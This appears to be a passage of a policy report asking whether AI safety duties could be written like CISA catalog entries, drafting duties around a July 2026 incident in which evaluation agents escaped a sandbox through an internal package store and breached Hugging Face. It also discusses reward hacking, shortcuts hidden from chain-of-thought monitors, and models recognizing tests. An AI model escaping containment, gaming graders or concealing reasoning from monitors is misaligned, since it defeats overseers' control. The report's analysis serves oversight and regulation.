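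OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them, since loss of control without an injury generally isn't reportable. The state learned the total only by investigating, and wouldn't have needed to ask if it already had access to the company's incident log. Smalley quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and similar material.

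The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and the judge to order it to change its practices. Those remedies could matter far more than the fines.

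This is a standard in Kaplow's sense. "Unfair" is broad enough to cover a kind of accident that SB 53's definition misses, but OpenAI and its competitors won't know exactly what it required of them until a court decides.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the general pace of development. The legislation would let the government block training it considered too risky. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

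The speed limit comes closest to a narrow mandate. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The required act and the deadline are clear, and the duty concerns how the company develops AI rather than what it publishes. The trigger is weak, because two experts could easily disagree about whether a model is "much stronger" than the last one. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing several modest improvements instead of one large one.

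Checking whether a company had waited would require a lot of access. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. To prove that it had waited, a company would need records of which model did each of thousands of routine tasks, and nobody could check those records from outside.

Embedded evaluators are the obvious candidates to check compliance, since Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's. DHS lacked that kind of access and had to take agencies' word that they had fixed their network devices. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to embedding evaluators and has begun working with them. Their effectiveness would depend heavily on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can report a violation to the government without the company's permission.

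David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means rules that an industry has shaped to serve itself, often by hampering smaller competitors. Sacks had welcomed the accord in September as a sign that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, so he objects to these compulsory rules more than to the companies' role in safety.

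The objection has some force. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation above $2 trillion, and it can pay for audits and resident evaluators much more easily than a new competitor. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would reduce that problem by exempting small companies. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would bind whichever company had just built the strongest model and give its rivals two or three months to catch up. But a company's motive for proposing a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good, and legislators could adopt the idea while setting the thresholds themselves.

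Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei's role for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is an argument for stricter public control, so he and Sacks would draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same suspicion.

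Others think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a company could fully comply with a 90-day wait, and evaluators could confirm it, without making its next model safe.

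## Whether AI safety duties could be written like catalog entries

No AI safety law now in force requires a company to fix a particular fault by a particular date. Writing AI duties the way CISA writes catalog entries would require counterparts to the identifier, the evidence of exploitation, the remedy, the outside test and the deadline.

The catalog already includes flaws in AI software. In May 2025, CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks on its own). The flaw let an attacker run code on a Langflow server without logging in, and the developers had released a corrected version. But the catalog doesn't list faults in a model's behavior, such as a chatbot giving dangerous help whenever a user presents the request as fiction, even if thousands of people use the trick.

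### A counterpart for each part

| Part of a catalog entry | Nearest AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | An entry number in an AI flaw or incident database | The databases don't share a numbering system |
| Evidence of exploitation | The log of a real incident, or a failure that an outsider can reproduce | The company usually holds the logs |
| Available fix | A filter, tighter permissions, retraining or withdrawal | Retraining may leave the fault in place or cause a new one |
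| Outside test | Repeating the prompts, or inspecting the test environment | The model may recognize the test; inspection needs inside access |
| Deadline | A company's own rule for pausing a run | Little public data on how long fixes take |

In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI, modeled partly on the one for software. They called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a shared way to get each report to everyone it affects.

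Existing reporting systems are a long way from that. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases, and found forms with as few as 7 fields and as many as 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept reports only about their own systems, so someone who finds a trick that works on all three companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A CVE record that named a firewall but not the affected versions would cause the same problem.

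Longpre and colleagues built a form that sends one machine-readable report to many recipients and works with both CVE records and AVID, a database of AI flaws. The form is meant for coordination and doesn't format reports for regulators. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That breadth suits a reporting form, which should miss as little as possible, but the definition would be a weak trigger for a legal duty because two companies with different policies could disagree about whether the same behavior is a flaw.

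Evidence of actual incidents is even scarcer. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior it had seen in its models over the previous six months. The framework sets out what each future report will contain, so these reports are probably the closest thing to catalog entries for model behavior. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, whereas CISA can list a flaw even if the vendor says nothing.

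The other three parts are easier to judge in a concrete duty. The table drafts three, with deadlines chosen only for illustration.

| | Fix or withdraw a model | Monitor training | Cut internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outside tester reproduces a serious safeguard failure | A reinforcement learning run starts on a model above a set level of capability | An agent gets into a system or network outside its permitted limits |
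| Required act | Block the failure or take the model out of service | Monitor the whole run | Close every route to the live internet from all runs of that kind |
| Deadline | 3 days | Before the run starts | 24 hours |
| Evidence | Results of repeating the test | A list of all runs, matched to monitoring records | Network settings and a connection test from inside |
| Checker | The outside tester | An auditor with access to company records | An outside security team, before access resumes |

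### Fixing or withdrawing a model

A safeguard fails when a user gets help that the developer meant to block, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Under the draft duty, the tester would give the developer the exact prompts, model version and settings, and the developer would have three days to stop the prompts from working.

The trigger has to be narrow. People find many ways around safeguards and often post them on social media, so a duty that covered all of them would leave few models in service. An AI regulator could keep the trigger narrow, as CISA does with the catalog, by limiting the duty to failures that give substantial help with mass killing or a major cyberattack. But experts would have to judge how substantial the help was, which is much harder than reading a version number.

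Testing the fix is also harder, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the safeguard still fails 3% of the time, a tester who repeats the prompts 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails once in 10,000 attempts, the same tester will see no failures 99% of the time, yet an attacker who tries 100,000 times can expect about ten successes. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable failure rate and require enough tests to detect it. It would also need to vary the wording, or a company could block the reported sentences and leave close paraphrases working.

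A company can often add a filter or change a model's standing instructions within three days. Like Oracle's workarounds for PeopleSoft, these measures can greatly reduce the danger without removing the fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But about 700 agents took part in the July break-in, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven.

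Withdrawing a model is the counterpart of taking a machine off the network, and it works only while the company controls the model. Once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, so a duty to withdraw would achieve very little.

### Monitoring every training run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts it rates well, which makes similar behavior more likely. Developers can monitor these runs by having a second model read the first one's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. The draft duty concerns coverage, the share of runs that the company monitors.

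OpenAI expanded its monitoring quickly after the break-in. Before July 2026, it monitored many of its reinforcement learning runs on frontier models and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the break-in began. In August it announced that it required monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, though its technical report, published the same day, described the expansion as still under way. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

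OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a good argument for monitoring coverage, but the estimate is generous because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring.

A regulator could write this duty now, since at least one company already does what it would require. The hard part is keeping a complete list of runs. A company could monitor every run on its list and still miss one that nobody had recorded, just as an agency can patch every server in its inventory and miss a forgotten one. Anthropic had this problem when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. According to SecurityWeek, the search had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August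 while gathering material for an outside investigator. That batch contained a fourth case, from January 2026.

For large training runs, an auditor could build the list independently. A run occupies many chips for days or weeks, so it appears in the records of the systems that assign computing time, and the auditor could compare those with the monitoring records. Short evaluations would be easier to overlook.

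Even at full coverage, a duty that counted only how many runs were monitored would treat a careless monitor the same as an excellent one. Google's experience suggests that it would be a mistake to also set a limit on how much bad behavior the monitors find.

### When training distorts the measure

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

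Reinforcement learning can produce this result without the model planning it. A model loses reward if it writes that it is about to take a shortcut, but it may keep the reward if it takes the same shortcut without mentioning it, so training reinforces leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning. Someone who read the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the change and more than one in three after it.

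If a regulator had capped the number of openly discussed shortcuts, Google would have reported a 61% improvement while the reasoning became a worse guide to what the model did. Google applied the penalty by accident, but a company facing fines for exceeding the cap would have a reason to apply one deliberately. CISA doesn't have this problem with patches, because a firewall doesn't learn to display a different version number when it is scanned.

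The safer duty is to run the monitoring, respond to what it finds, and keep its results out of the training reward. For this reason, Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. But a company can break such a rule without noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to also train on the chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, partly to prevent this from happening again. An auditor could check the settings for each run, which would be more useful than counting the problems the company reported.

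### The July 2026 break-in

The duty to cut internet access is the easiest to test against a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store that could reach the internet.

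Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

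The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates below. The last column shows how the draft duty would apply.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect of the draft duty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails | None, unless failed attempts count |
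| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet this way; around this time an internal team notices forbidden access | Cut access within 24 hours |
| 26 June | Agents in an evaluation gain administrator access to Artifactory | Cut access once anyone notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation; they advise that it needn't stop | Cut access within 24 hours |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken over Artifactory, and they shut it down | Cut access within 24 hours |
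| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | No restart without an outside test |
| 8–9 July | Agents regain internet access through a different flaw in Artifactory | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, stops the evaluations and tells Hugging Face | |

The duty would have applied 46 days before the compromise began if OpenAI had acted on what its internal team saw in May, 14 days before if it had acted on the June alert, and six days before if it had waited for the discovery in July. Even six days would have been enough time to cut a connection.

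The May date would apply only if the duty covered training as well as evaluations, because those agents were in training, and if it counted what any employee had seen. The leaders responsible for the July response didn't know the significance of the message board, although another team had noticed it six weeks earlier. Under BOD 26-04, an agency's time can start with a public listing. An escape inside a company has no public date, so the company's own records have to show when somebody first knew.

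### What cutting access would have to mean

A duty to "cut live internet access" could have failed completely in July, because OpenAI had already cut it in the ordinary sense by giving the sandboxes no direct connection. The agents still got out through Artifactory, and OpenAI later concluded that its restriction had "proved insufficient". Agencies had similarly marked Cisco firewalls as "patched" in error.

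The duty therefore has to cover indirect routes. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI tried a narrower repair, blocking the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and removing a shared credential, but agents found another flaw within days. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly from the machine hosting its sandbox, and the agent then went through Artifactory. Without Artifactory, that attempt would probably have failed, though the agents might have found another route. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment altogether, which is closer to what the duty should require.

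Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in August. By default, cybersecurity evaluations must run in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic wrote the rule after three incidents in which an outside partner mistakenly left the internet connected, even though the models had been told they had no internet access. A simple connection test from inside the sandbox would have revealed the error.

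Such a test is much weaker against an unknown flaw. An outside team could have examined Artifactory on 7 July, found nothing, and approved the restart. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before an evaluation starts. These attempts may find flaws that a person would miss, but a few of them can't find everything that thousands of agents may find over several days. The best evidence of compliance is a short list of permitted connections, since every service on the list is a possible way out.

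Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that face an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it. This request could be a narrow duty by itself and would take little work to meet. OpenAI couldn't easily have confirmed solvability for all 898 ExploitGym tasks, but it could have set aside the 198 that no model had solved.

Cutting access also has a drawback, because some evaluations need the internet. A company that never tests its agents on live websites may first learn how they behave there after customers are using them. Anthropic accepted that risk, at least for a time, in October 2026. It cut live web access from its internal evaluations after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Copies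 of websites can replace some of this testing, but only if agents can't reach live pages through them. OpenAI's web cache could fetch live pages, and in May agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face.

If an escape triggers an expensive shutdown, employees have a reason to avoid looking for escapes or to call them something else. An outside checker with its own access would reduce this problem. The July investigation came close in some respects. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI invited them, set the scope, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR disclosed that, while drafting the report, it had considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting investigators. It stood by its conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to see more.

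The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to go further and trace misbehavior to its causes in training. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the July investigation called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and for a law making such investigations compulsory above a set level of severity. A quick investigation of the facts would be enough for the draft duty, since the checker needs to know only whether an agent got out and whether the routes are closed.

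### Behavior without a patch

The internet duty works fairly well because it concerns networks, which are ordinary computer systems. Duties about a model's behavior have more serious problems, the first being that retraining isn't like installing a patch. A patch changes particular lines of code and makes the same correction on every machine that installs it. Retraining adjusts a vast number of values at once, and nobody can read them to confirm that the fault is gone.

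Anthropic did something close to patching a model in February 2026. While training Mythos Preview, it noticed signs that the model was learning to get high marks from the scoring system instead of doing its tasks. For example, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a copy saved three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training. This worked because Anthropic noticed the problem early. If a fault has developed over months, going back far enough to remove it may mean losing most of the training.

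Different faults can also have the same cause. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A regulator with a catalog of behaviors might have listed these as three faults and accepted three fixes without requiring any change to the training that caused them all.

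In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks gradual development can work if developers trace each problem to its underlying cause, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they keep patching the latest symptom. A catalog of behaviors would encourage such patching, because a company could close an entry by making the symptom disappear.

A list of faulty training tasks might avoid the problem. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix and put them back only after fixing them. Each had an identifiable defect and a clear remedy, much like a flaw in CISA's catalog. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, but a duty to remove a flagged task until someone repairs it would still be far easier to check than a duty to remove a tendency from a finished model.

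A model may also recognize a test and behave better because of it. According to the part of Claude Haiku 4.5's system card that Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model also knew this in some cases without writing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognizes evaluations and deliberately underperforms in them. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treated awareness of testing as a limit on fixed tests and described other methods to use alongside them, including monitoring models in training and in use.

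A model's ability to detect tests weakens the duty to fix or withdraw it more than the other two duties. If a model passes the repeat test only because it detects the test, the company can close the case while the fault remains. The monitoring and internet duties depend on records and network settings, which don't change when a model detects that it is being checked.

### Near misses as triggers

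CISA normally adds a vulnerability to its catalog only after attackers have used it. This is often tolerable for software, because the first attack alerts thousands of other potential victims. An AI accident could be so large that a rule requiring proof of real harm would take effect too late to help.

But an incident could trigger a duty even if it caused no harm, since CISA already counts failed attacks as exploitation. By that standard, OpenAI would have had an entry on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes how early the signals came, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them sooner. Even the break-in was a near miss compared with what a more capable group of agents might do.

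BOD 26-04 can set a three-day deadline even before any known attack, based on the answers to its questions about the flaw and the machine. An AI regulator could ask similar questions about a test environment, such as whether agents have a route to outside systems, whether they can act without a person's approval, and whether one has tried to escape before. A run with enough "yes" answers would need stronger isolation before it started, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

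Under a new rule OpenAI set for itself, when a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule has a clear trigger, action and deadline, and the alert log would provide evidence of compliance, so it lacks only an outside checker. On 27 June, staff confirmed that an alert was about real activity but let the evaluation continue. If the new rule had applied to that alert, they would have had to pause the evaluation.

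Near misses are useful only if somebody notices them, and a trigger that is too sensitive could stop research several times a day. A more basic problem is that the reply assumes dangerous systems will make smaller mistakes first. The agents in May and June made such mistakes and left plenty of evidence, but a model that recognizes tests well and behaves carefully until it has a real opportunity might not make them.

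### Principles first, or rules now

People who eventually want specific AI rules may still think it is too early to write them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) makes the most developed case for starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure. It acknowledges that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce. But such rules can become outdated quickly and encourage companies to meet the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose, and a regulator that doesn't yet know which practices work may require the wrong ones.

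Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start by requiring companies to follow high-level principles, closely supervise how they do so, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Regulation should probably become more specific over time. This is close to the case for management-based regulation, except that they expect it to be a stage. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to improve them.

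The July break-in supports their worry about outdated rules. A regulator writing a containment rule in June 2026 could easily have banned "direct internet access" in hacking evaluations. OpenAI would have complied, and the agents would still have got out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes something more flexible. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it describes its guidelines as early and expects them to change. Such a document could cover an indirect route that no rule had named, if its writers thought of it.

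The same case is also evidence against leaving everything to judgment. OpenAI had good reason to keep its agents contained, and its staff were free to decide what an alert meant. In June they decided the evaluation could continue. It is hard for people on call to weigh a new kind of risk in a hurry. Unlike a principle that the company should contain its models safely, a fixed rule would have made the decision for them.

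Two of the assumptions have also weakened for containment since 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at similar practices, including stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during evaluations. When competitors converge, a regulator has less need to guess what works. The effort of writing a rule is also easier to justify. Only a few companies train frontier models, but each may apply the rule to thousands of runs. For faults in a model's behavior, all three assumptions still look sound.

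A regulator can also vary the level of detail between rules and change it over time. CISA has revised its deadline rules several times. An AI law could state a general duty to contain models under test and let a regulator maintain the specific requirements, with a short review period. Under such a law, the regulator could have banned direct connections in June and indirect ones in August. The regulator would need the expertise that Schuett and colleagues want governments to build, and would have to learn about each escape quickly enough to act on it.

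It would be premature to set even a provisional deadline for fixing or withdrawing a model. CISA could defend deadlines of two weeks or three days because it had years of data on how fast agencies install patches. Nobody has published comparable figures on how long developers take to correct a safeguard failure, or how often the failure returns. A regulator could start by requiring developers to report both.
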